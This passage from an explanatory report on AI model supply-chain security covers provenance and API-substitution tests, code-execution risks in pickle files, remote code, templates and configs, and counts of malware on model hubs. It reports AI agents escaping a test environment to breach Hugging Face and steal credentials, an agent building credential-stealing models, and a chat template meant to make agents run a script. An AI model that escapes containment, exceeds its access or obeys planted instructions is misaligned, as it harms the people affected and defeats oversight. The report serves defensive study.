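where $\mu_i$ is the control's agreement rate and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the two rates. For control A, this is $0.11 / 0.0215 \approx 5.1$. Three comparisons give chance three opportunities to mislead, so the test applies a correction: the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. All three pass, and the shop concludes that it has found a relative.

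If the shop adds control D, an unrelated model that also specialises in customer service and agrees on 400 prompts, the parent's lead shrinks to 20, $z$ falls to 0.9, and the p-value rises to 0.18, so the test no longer detects a relationship. With 10,000 prompts and the same percentages, $z$ would be 2.9 and the test would detect one again, although a lead of two percentage points could easily come from similar training data.

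The real experiments showed the same trade-off, with more prompts improving recall but reducing precision. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, precision was 90 to 95 per cent and recall 80 to 90 per cent with 3,000 prompts per model. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent in the collection of general-purpose models and to below 10 per cent in the collection that included medical and coding models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, half as many as the shop's model.

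Zhu and colleagues got poor results when they used only outputs to test whether models were related. In their data, Llama 2's predictions differed more from those of CodeLlama, which descends from it, than from those of the first Llama, which was trained independently. This is compatible with the findings of Nikolić and colleagues, who take one derived model and ask which candidate parent it most resembles. But heavy fine-tuning can change a model's behavior so much that an output test misses its parent.

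Both methods become awkward when the pool contains several relatives of a model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes repeatedly picking out significantly similar models until none remain, which should produce a set that contains all the true relatives with a chosen probability. A short list of candidates would already help the shop, which could then download their weights and run the stronger tests.

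### Does a hosted service run the model it names?

If the shop rents an open model from a cloud host, the host may have quantized the model to save money or swapped in a cheaper one. A single odd answer doesn't prove that it did, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, both from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. The comparison counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If $k$ is that count, $P$ the trusted copy and $Q$ the service, the distance between them is

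$$\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)].$$

The first two terms measure how similar each source's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar the answers are across sources. The expected result is zero for identical models. The tester compares the trusted copy with itself many times to learn how large the result can get by chance.

In summer 2024, the researchers checked 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

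Quantization, a hidden watermark or a faulty sampling setting can each cause a test to fail, so a failure doesn't prove fraud. But some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and that is a different company's model. These results are now too old to guide a choice of provider.

More recent audits have looked at *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three such services. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' answers on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test would not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

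*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, which a cheaper model tends to answer differently. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate, because a method with a true rate of 17 per cent would still raise no false alarms in that many about one time in twenty.

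Partial substitution is harder to catch. If a reseller sends one request in twenty to a cheaper model, an audit of 250 answers will contain only about 12 or 13 from that model. Honest providers also alter answers through sampling settings and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) separates the two cases by relying on a difference in their effects: such settings tend to shift all the answers together, while occasional substitution leaves a few answers that look wrong for the claimed model. It reports detecting low rates of substitution with few queries. To make an audit harder for a provider to recognize, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses ordinary-looking questions and sends each only once. But *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers tuned a weaker model to pass as a stronger one in fingerprint audits.

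### Distillation, disguise and safety

No test covered here can reliably show that one model was distilled from another. Zhu and colleagues define a student model as independent of its teacher, and Horwitz and colleagues list distillation as an unsolved problem. An output test may show that a student answers like its teacher, but shared training data can produce the same resemblance. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which looks for family traits in the mathematical structure of the weights, also names distillation and merging among the practices that make origins harder to trace.

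Deliberate disguise also makes a model's origin harder to trace. Nikolić and colleagues treat opponents who know their test as out of scope. *FNF* (2026) notes that reordering and rescaling weights defeats direct comparison, and that changing a model's dimensions prevents most existing fingerprints from working.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its fingerprint tracks a model's internal computation on a set of test inputs, and it still worked when an attacker who knew the full method, but not the owner's test inputs, trained a copy of the model to evade it. This is some evidence of robustness, but the attack came from the fingerprint's own designers, and an outside team with a different attack could get a different result.

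Confirming a model's origin doesn't show that the model is safe. A close match with a backdoored base model doesn't show whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning. A fine-tuner can also add a backdoor while changing the weights so little that the model still matches its harmless parent. An audit of a hosted service would also miss that backdoor unless one of the audit's prompts happened to contain the trigger. Comparing weights also requires opening the suspect file, which is risky if the file is a pickle.

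## How can loading a model run someone else's code?

Loading a model runs someone else's code whenever the loading software treats part of the download as instructions. An attacker can put those instructions in a pickle weight file, in Python files that ship with a new architecture, or in a template or setting that the software evaluates. The code runs with all the permissions of the program that loaded the model.

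### Pickle files contain instructions

Python's developers designed pickle to save almost any object in a program, not just numbers. A pickle file is therefore a list of instructions that a program inside Python, called a *virtual machine*, carries out one at a time. To save a list of the numbers 3 and 4, Python writes instructions to make an empty list, place 3 and 4 on a stack (a pile of intermediate values) and move them into the list. To save a calendar date, it writes the name of the function that makes dates, the day, month and year, and an instruction to call that function.

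The call instruction works with any function that Python can import, including functions that run operating-system commands. A programmer can choose the function by giving an object a method named `__reduce__`, which Python calls when it saves the object. An attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker saves an ordinary model and adds an instruction to call a function of their choice.
2. A user downloads the file and opens it with a standard loading function.
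3. Python carries out the instructions in order. When it reaches the added one, it imports the function and calls it.
4. The remaining instructions build the real weights, and the user gets a working model.

Checking afterwards that the result really is a model doesn't help, because the harmful call has already happened.

Most of a weight file doesn't need pickle. PyTorch's own format stores the numbers in separate blocks and uses pickle mainly to describe how to assemble them into *tensors*, the named arrays that make up a model. Researchers used pickle because it also let them save training settings and other objects without extra work.

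### Removing the instructions, or restricting them

The safetensors format has no instructions, so it offers no way to request a function call. A file begins with an eight-byte number that gives the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and everything after it is numbers. A matrix of 16-bit numbers with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns must take up $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 33{,}554{,}432$ bytes, so the loader can check the header against the file before it uses the data. Someone could still exploit a bug in the loader.

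PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has an option called `weights_only` that reads pickle with a restricted virtual machine. The machine calls only functions on an approved list, such as those that rebuild tensors. If a file refers to any other function, loading stops with an error. PyTorch turned the option on by default in version 2.6, released in January 2025.

In PyTorch versions before 2.6, a flaw in this restriction (CVE-2025-32434) let an attacker craft a file that ran code even with `weights_only` on. In response, *Force torch>=2.6 with torch.load to avoid vulnerability issue (#37785)*, a change submitted by Cyrilvallez, stopped Transformers from using `torch.load` with those versions.

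A program can also fail to set the option. Corgea's *HuggingFace Transformers allows for arbitrary code execution in the `Trainer` class* describes a case in Transformers' fine-tuning code. When a developer resumed an interrupted training run, the library loaded the random-number generator's state from a pickle file without setting `weights_only`. On PyTorch versions below 2.6, resuming from a stranger's saved run could therefore execute code in that file, even if the weights were in safetensors. Transformers fixed this in version 5.0.0rc3.

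Safetensors and `weights_only` protect the computer that opens the weights, but they can't detect whether somebody has altered them, and they don't cover the other files in the repository.

### Python files in the repository

A model's computation depends on both its weights and the order in which a program combines them. `config.json` can describe that order only if the library loading the model already has code for its architecture. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new method for encoding the positions of words. Its inventors have to publish the Python code that applies it, or every user would have to write their own. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, came with such code. Transformers later added its own code for the architecture.

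When a repository contains custom code, `from_pretrained` works as follows:

1. It reads `config.json`. An entry called `auto_map` connects each standard part, such as the model or its configuration, to a class in a named Python file. That file can be in another repository, under another account.
2. If the caller has not set `trust_remote_code`, the library uses its own code for the architecture. If it has none, it asks for consent or stops with an error.
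3. With consent, it downloads the Python file, along with any files in the same repository that it needs, and copies them to a local cache.
4. It imports the file. Importing a Python file runs the statements in it, so hostile code can act before the library has built anything.
5. It builds the model from the class in the file and fills in the weights.

`trust_remote_code` controls whether steps 3 to 5 run. It doesn't inspect the code, limit what the code can do or record which version the user has read. Someone who reviews the files on Monday and loads the main branch on Friday may run different code. Pinning the model to a commit prevents this when the code is in the model's repository. If `auto_map` points to another repository, the caller has to pin that repository separately with `code_revision`.

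Siddiq and colleagues consider three ways to exploit this consent. An attacker can copy a popular model, change its code and publish the result as an improved version. They can steal the account of a trusted model maker. They can also tamper with the files on the way to the user or in the user's cache, so that later loads run the altered code even though the original repository is clean.

### How many models ship their own code?

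The study counted repositories with custom loading code on five platforms. OpenCSG is a general hub, like Hugging Face and ModelScope. OpenMMLab specialises in computer vision, and PyTorch Hub is a small catalogue of models that PyTorch can load directly.

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | all | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | all | 16 | 16 |
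| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

Every model counts equally in these shares, whether it is unused or has millions of downloads, so the shares don't show how often users are asked for consent. They are also approximate, because the researchers counted any repository that had the hub's custom-code tag or contained Python files with certain names, and some of those files may never run. For the security analysis, the researchers traced which files the loading process could reach and kept 67,009 of 128,487.

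Uploads of models with custom code to Hugging Face peaked at 4,898 in April 2025. The paper attributes the peak to the releases of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. But Qwen 3 came out on 29 April, so it can explain very little of that month's total.

The researchers then ran several *static analysers*, programs that look for risky patterns in code without running it. One, Bandit, flagged 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78 per cent of its findings there were ordinary `assert` statements, which rarely matter for security. Another, Semgrep, flagged 4.6 per cent. About two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified there involved unsafe deserialization, mostly through pickle, and it found 494 uses of `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code. These warnings are not proven vulnerabilities, but they show that a user who avoids pickle weights may still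 end up using pickle by agreeing to run the model's code.

Bandit also reported 3,803 places on Hugging Face where custom code downloaded other files from the hub without pinning their version. A user who has read such a model's code and pinned the model's version can still receive new files from a third party at the next load.

The study compared the platforms' protections as of October 2025, including who may publish, whether the platform checks uploads automatically, what warnings users see and whether the code runs in isolation. It found that the platforms enforce security unevenly and that many loading practices rely on unsafe defaults. Some of the difference comes from the platforms' size and design. A platform with 26 repositories can have a person review each one, while Hugging Face receives thousands of models a day. Users of Transformers give consent through `trust_remote_code`,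 PyTorch Hub has a similar option, `trust_repo`, and OpenMMLab has its own loading library.

Automatic checks on the large hubs focus mainly on serialized model files. When the researchers ran four common scanners on their collection, none reported anything in the Python code that loading a model could run. Users therefore largely have to decide for themselves whether to allow remote code, and the researchers found persistent confusion about what that consent means in the 612 developer discussions they reviewed.

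### Templates that run as programs

A template is a text with slots that a program fills in. Most chat templates use the template language Jinja2, which accepts names in slots as well as loops, conditions and expressions that call functions on Python objects. A chat template needs some of these features, for instance to loop through a conversation's messages and mark who wrote each one.

*Template injection* happens when an outsider controls the template and not just the values that go into it. The attack has three steps:

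1. The attacker publishes a file that contains a template with a hostile expression in one of its slots.
2. A program reads the file and passes the template to Jinja2.
3. Jinja2 evaluates the expression. Python objects have links to their classes and to other parts of the running program, and without restrictions the expression can follow those links to a function that runs commands.

Jinja2 offers a *sandbox*, a mode that blocks those links, and Transformers uses it for chat templates. Until May 2024, the package llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, evaluated the chat template in a GGUF file without the sandbox (CVE-2024-34359). A GGUF file holds its weights as plain numbers, so users had reason to think it was as safe as safetensors. The sandbox protects the computer, but it does not restrict the text a template adds to the conversation, which an attacker can use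 to alter the model's answers.

### Configuration files that start a download

Most entries in `config.json` are numbers and names, which a careful user would not expect to run code. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* shows how one entry could run code even with `trust_remote_code` off. Three separate decisions by the library's developers made this possible.

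Transformers copied every entry in the file onto its internal configuration object, including entries meant only for the library's own use. One of those internal entries selected the program for *attention*, the calculation a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. In March 2025, the developers had added a way to download faster attention programs, called kernels, from Hugging Face. If the internal entry had the form of an account and repository name, the library downloaded the Python package at that address and imported it without asking for consent.

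The developers had partly anticipated the danger. They removed the internal entry when saving a configuration. When reading one, they overrode a similar, publicly named entry but did not filter out the internal one. The public record of the flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, lists the same causes. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw on 4 March 2026, about six months after the first vulnerable release, 4.56.0.

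Developers and automated systems downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times in those months, a figure that SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* repeats. This figure greatly overstates the number of people at risk, because a single build server can account for thousands of downloads and the attack also required an optional package called `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. But Pluto Security says the package is common on GPU servers, which tend to hold valuable credentials. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly downloads.

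A related flaw affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026), version 5.2.0 of Transformers took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own `config.json` when loading a nested configuration. An uploader could therefore enable remote code even when the user had refused it. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025) describes a third flaw, in which a malicious checkpoint could run code when a user converted the configuration of SEW, a speech model.

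CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) concerns a feature that lets a repository supply its own method for generating text. Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 downloaded the Python file for this feature to the local cache before asking the user whether to trust it. If the user declined, the file did not run, but it stayed on the disk, where a later load that the user did trust might pick it up. When the centre published its note on 1 September 2026, it knew of no patch and advised users to inspect or clear the module cache from time to time.

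### The Diffusers flaws: checking one download and loading another

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound, with about 7 million downloads a month. It uses the same consent option as Transformers. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, found several ways around it. The two work for the security company Zafran, and they traced all the variants to the distance between the check and the loading. Before version 0.38.0, the library took these steps:

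1. It downloaded the repository's main configuration file on its own.
2. It checked whether the repository asked to run custom code. If it did, and the user had not consented, loading stopped.
3. It downloaded the rest of the repository in a second request.
4. It read the configuration again, this time from the downloaded copy, worked out which Python file to import and imported it.

Step 4 did not repeat the check from step 2, and unless the caller had pinned a revision, each request fetched the latest version. An owner who changed the repository between steps 1 and 3 could pass the check with a harmless configuration and then deliver another one with hostile code. This *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw is identified as CVE-2026-45804 and has a severity score of 7.5.

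The attacker has very little time. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds in local tests, while the advisory text in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42205 · Pypi · Diffusers* gives about 0.5. Nobody could reliably hit a chosen victim this way, but the owner of a popular repository could make the change again and again and wait for somebody to fall into the gap. Suppose a repository gets 10,000 new downloads a day, evenly spread. The expected number of downloads caught by one change is

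$$\frac{10{,}000}{86{,}400} \times 0.3 \approx 0.035,$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. On average, the attacker would need about 29 changes to catch one victim. At ten downloads a day, it would take about 29,000.

The owner would also have to undo each change quickly. Anyone who began a download while the hostile version was in place would see an error when the check failed, and enough errors would draw attention. Users who already had all the files in their cache were safe from this variant, because the library then skipped the second request. Users who had pinned a commit were also safe, because both requests would fetch the same files.

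The other variants did not depend on timing, because the check and the loader followed different rules. In CVE-2026-44827, when the user named no custom code, the loader converted the missing value to text and looked for a Python file with that name. The check did not look for that file, so an uploader who included one could run code on every computer that loaded the model. The pipeline, the object that connects the model's parts, still worked normally. Pinning would not have helped, since the hostile file could have been there from the start.

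A GitHub user named Vancir reported three more variants, which share the identifier CVE-2026-44513. In one, a caller took the model from one repository and the pipeline code from another, but the library checked only the model repository's list of files. In the other two, the caller loaded a model from a local folder, so the library never ran the check, which was part of the download function. Keeping its own copy of a model would therefore not have protected the shop if the copy already contained hostile code.

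Zafran reported its findings on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released version 0.38.0 on 30 April. The new version performs the check at the point where the library loads any Python module. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* likewise attributes Vancir's variants to a check placed in the download function instead of where the code is loaded. As of 15 July, the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) listed a proof of concept for the timing flaw but no active exploitation.

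Zaban and Shani found a similar flaw in Transformers, which affects only users who have consented to remote code. The library records the exact commit when it downloads the configuration, but some of its functions do not pass that commit on when they fetch the Python file. If the repository's owner has uploaded a new version in the meantime, the user gets the new code. The library prints a warning that it has downloaded a new file, then runs the file anyway. An owner could upload hostile code briefly, then remove it and delete the commit from the repository's history, leaving little evidence of the attack there.

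Zafran and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* both report that Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged this flaw as of 27 July 2026. Zafran's post gives no fixed version or CVE identifier. Updating Diffusers doesn't change the code in Transformers, so until a fix is confirmed, users who rely on remote code should pin that code to a commit they have reviewed.

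### The July 2026 breach: a hub opens strangers' files too

Hugging Face's website shows a preview of a dataset's first rows. To produce it, the company's servers open files that strangers have uploaded, which exposes the hub to much the same risk as a user who loads a model. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents used this preview system to break into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they had escaped from their test environment.

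The agents used two features of dataset files. The first is in HDF5, a format for large scientific tables, where a file can refer to numbers stored in another file. The agents published a dataset that pointed to files on Hugging Face's server. OpenAI's technical report describes how the server opened those files and returned their contents, including credentials, as if they were rows of data. No outside code ran at this stage.

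The second feature was template evaluation. A dataset can include a description of where its pieces are stored, and the software that read this description evaluated Jinja2 expressions in it without a sandbox. An agent put a hostile expression in the description, which made the server run an operating-system command.

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, differs slightly from this. It refers to two ways of running code, a "remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection. In a later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company agrees with OpenAI that the first method only read files. The security company Elastic also reads the timeline as a clarification of the disclosure. The breach is therefore an example of template injection, helped by credentials that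 the agents had obtained without running any code.

From the preview system, the agents went much further:

- They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets.
- They gained full control of at least one of the machines on which those servers ran, and administrator-level access to other groups of machines. This took less than 13 hours from the first server.
- They collected credentials for cloud services, the company's private network, its code repositories and its messaging platform.
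- They read rows and archives from some private datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

On 13 July, they used a stolen key to change code in a private repository and propose merging the change. This triggered automated tests, which ran their code. According to OpenAI, nobody merged or released the change, and the proposal was later closed. If the change had been included in a published library, the breach could have spread to users who had never opened the hostile dataset.

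Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications it hosts for users. It also said it had verified that its published packages and container images (ready-made software bundles for servers) were clean. These are the company's own findings from three days after the intrusion, when it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data. Finding no evidence of tampering also gives less assurance than comparing every public file with an earlier copy. A user who had recorded a model's hashes before 11 July could check whether its files had changed.

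Other automatic services on a hub carry the same risk. To convert models to another format or test them for visitors, a hub has to open files that strangers upload, as the earlier weakness in Hugging Face's conversion service had shown. An attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to download such a file, because the hub opens it automatically.

Hugging Face closed both entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Forkast reports two further changes that would limit the damage if somebody took over a dataset server again. The servers can no longer reach the internal address that issues temporary cloud credentials, which the agents had used. The company also gave each group of machines its own credential for the service that connects them, so one stolen credential no longer gives access to every group.

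## How many models on hubs are malicious, and who catches them?

Researchers who checked models individually have confirmed at most a few dozen malicious ones per search, on hubs that hold millions of models. Automatic scanners have flagged tens of thousands. The numbers differ so much mainly because they measure different things, although news reports often treat them as equivalent.

A *flagged* model has set off a scanner. A *vulnerable* model leaves its users open to attack even if its maker meant no harm, for instance because it loads only when PyTorch's restrictions are off. A *malicious* model contains something that somebody added to harm its users. Scanners flag many harmless models and miss some malicious ones.

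Hugging Face's developers, for example, keep a tiny image model on the hub to test their own software. It is among the 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues took from Protect AI, all of which their paper calls vulnerable.

### Five counts

The security researcher Düzgün searched Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 as part of his Malspark project and found five malicious repositories, all containing GGUF files. The hub then had 3,273,389 public model repositories, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). GGUF Radar, the tool he released, looks for hidden programs and suspicious chat templates only in GGUF files. Five in 226,310 is therefore a fairer rate than five in 3.27 million, and it can't be extended to pickle files or Python code.

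Protect AI, which scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, has much larger numbers. The Next Web (2026) gives about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, out of more than four million that the company had examined. The four million probably includes several versions of the same models, since Hugging Face had fewer public models than that even in November 2026, and Nguyen and colleagues describe Protect AI's database as holding 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. Their own list of 16,977, from January 2026, may be shorter because it leaves out findings that were merely suspicious.

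Counts of malicious models can shrink considerably when someone checks each case. In early 2024, the security company JFrog reported roughly 100 models that took hidden, unwanted actions when a user loaded them, according to Goodin (2024), *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations. JFrog considered ten truly malicious, according to *Hugging Face*, a Russian news report from Ferra.ru. One of the malicious models gave an outsider remote control of the user's computer.

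In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked only at popular models, collecting 10,023 repositories that were less than a year old at the end of June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 still contained pickle files. Hugging Face had published scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files, labelling 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as benign when they used them to test other scanners.

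An anonymous, undated web page, *Canary*, claims to have found 24 malicious chat templates in 185,000 GGUF models. This is weak evidence. It also may not contradict Malspark's result, because the page counts as malicious any template that secretly changes what a model says, even without malware.

| Count | When | What was examined | Result | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Early 2024 | Models on Hugging Face | About 100 with hidden actions, 10 truly malicious | Unknown |
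| Protect AI | About April 2025 | 1.4 million repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious issues | About 37,000 |
| Qin and colleagues | Models from July 2025 to June 2026 | 8,859 scanned files in popular repositories | 21 labelled "unsafe", all classed as benign | About 2,400 labelled |
| Malspark | 26 November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 5 malicious | 22 |
| *Canary* | Undated | 185,000 GGUF models | 24 malicious templates | 130 |

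### Why the rates are so far apart

Protect AI's rate is about 1,700 times Malspark's. Much of the gap arises because Protect AI counted warnings, while Malspark counted attacks. Malspark's tool also doesn't check deserialization, which accounted for most of Protect AI's findings in the code that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

Malspark also counted only what was online on one day, and a one-day count will usually find few malicious models on a hub that removes them quickly. Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories from a single attack two days earlier, so they could not appear in Malspark's count. A database that keeps its old findings will keep growing even if the hub removes every malicious model.

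The count can also depend on what qualifies as a malicious repository. At the end of November, JFrog found at least 201 model repositories that belonged to a campaign against Roblox players. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that some of these repositories held fake pages and others were empty. The campaign also had 3,501 Spaces, which sent visitors through GitHub to a website with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The command installed a program that stole passwords. This campaign could add about forty times as many malicious repositories as Malspark found if every repository that takes part in an attack counts, but it adds none if a repository has to contain a malicious model.

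None of these counts measures the chance that the shop's next download is malicious. Attackers choose names that people are searching for. A developer who looks for an "uncensored" version of a new model the week it is released probably runs a much higher risk than one who downloads an established model from its maker's account.

### What attackers uploaded

In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS published a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. This is *typosquatting*, using a name that people will mistake for one they trust. The account copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository's instructions told users to run a script, which on Windows fetched a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Because users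 ran the script themselves, the attack didn't need a pickle file or the `trust_remote_code` option.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*), so they don't show how many victims there were, though they did make the repository more visible. HiddenLayer also found six other repositories with a similar script, and Hugging Face removed the imitation repository.

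In November, JFrog found a malicious model that an AI agent had apparently made. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. On the 24th, a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which contained a program for stealing credentials instead of working weights. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the machine that had made it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including an API key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the uploader was ARTEX, a hacking agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

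The model had three ways to run its code. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block two of them by default, and the third required the user to set `trust_remote_code`. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model that had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen data from anyone except its maker.

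In a simpler case, a small file was disguised as Alibaba's model Qwen2. Loading it gave an outsider remote control of the computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that the file stayed on the hub for three days and was downloaded 108 times. When the researchers found it, each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

Malspark's five repositories came from two accounts. One, Mir2k, had hidden a Windows *trojan* (a program that gives an attacker control of a computer) in two models. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that the models began their replies with a command, and the trojan started only if the user ran that command. The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a model whose chat template tried to make AI agents download and run a script by themselves.

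The five models had 2,428 downloads when Düzgün published his findings on 27 November, and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed them all, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. Far fewer people may have been in danger, because one person can download a model several times and Mir2k added the command that starts the trojan to its chat templates only on 26 November. Users who downloaded the models earlier and didn't update them would have had the trojan on their disks but nothing to start it. Reports disagree about how long the models were available without the command. Faisal dates the two uploads to 22 and 24 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates them to 14 and 16 November.

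Outside researchers found the malicious uploads in all of these cases. The cases may understate how much Hugging Face's own checks catch, because an upload that the hub catches early rarely makes the news. However, the hub doesn't always remove the models it flags. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository that the public could still download in May 2026 although the hub had flagged it as unsafe. When Ali loaded its weights in a controlled test, they ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers.

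Copies of a malicious model can also stay available after a hub removes it. Faisal reports that a copy of one timdedid model was still in Ollama's library after Hugging Face had disabled the five repositories. JFrog's researchers think the people behind the Roblox campaign planned for removal, expecting each set of pages to last only a couple of days and preparing the next set in advance.

### How scanners decide

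Most pickle scanners read the instructions in a file without executing them, identify the functions the file would import, and check their names against a list. Protect AI's open-source ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling uses a list of approved functions and reports everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches.

A list of forbidden functions misses dangerous functions that its writers don't know about. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions that could run code but were missing from PickleScan's list. A list of approved functions avoids this problem, but it flags anything unusual, including much of the code that machine-learning researchers write.

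Function names are also ambiguous. The Python function `getattr`, for instance, fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but some YOLO object-detection models need it to rebuild one of their components. A scanner that checks only the function's name has to treat the malicious file and the legitimate model alike.

Qin and colleagues measured how often the three scanners could read a file, and how often they raised a false alarm on benign files they could read. The benign files were the 21 "unsafe" ones and 685 others, from popular repositories, for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result.

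| Scanner | List | Files it could scan | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Approved functions | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Fickling's false-alarm rate makes it almost useless for sorting such files, although it could still help an expert who wants to see everything unusual. ModelScan's false-alarm rate looks much better, but the tool couldn't read three files in ten. All its false alarms came from the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe".

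Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers can also design files to get past scanners. When Qin and colleagues tried the three scanners on files of that kind, none could scan any of them. Qin and colleagues then found another weakness. ModelScan missed every file that exploited it, Fickling couldn't scan any of them, and PickleScan caught them all. A failed scan is visible, so a hub or company could block unscanned files. This would stop attacks that only make a scan fail, but it would also block some harmless models.

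Another approach is to trace what a file does. A tool called ModelTracer loads the model and records its actions, but by then any malicious code has already run, so it is safe only on an isolated machine. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, simulates the pickle virtual machine instead. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the pickle instructions in the same way as the library that would load the model, and follows them one by one without carrying out the dangerous ones.
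2. From this trace, it keeps the moments at which the file imports a function, calls it or alters an existing object, and discards the routine steps.
3. An automatic analysis judges whether the file uses each function in a way that makes sense for rebuilding a model.

On a test set of 959 benign and 92 malicious models, DITTO scanned every file, caught all 92 malicious models and raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of the benign ones, averaged over three runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect scanner, was 0.966. The best of the older scanners scored 0.776.

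These results come from DITTO's own designers, and the malicious files represent attacks they already knew. A perfect score on 92 such files is a poor guide to how well the scanner would detect files from an attacker who had studied it.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent is high when almost every file is harmless. If $p$ is the share of files that are malicious, and a scanner catches all of them, the share of its alarms that are real is

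$$\frac{p}{p + 0.007\,(1 - p)}.$$

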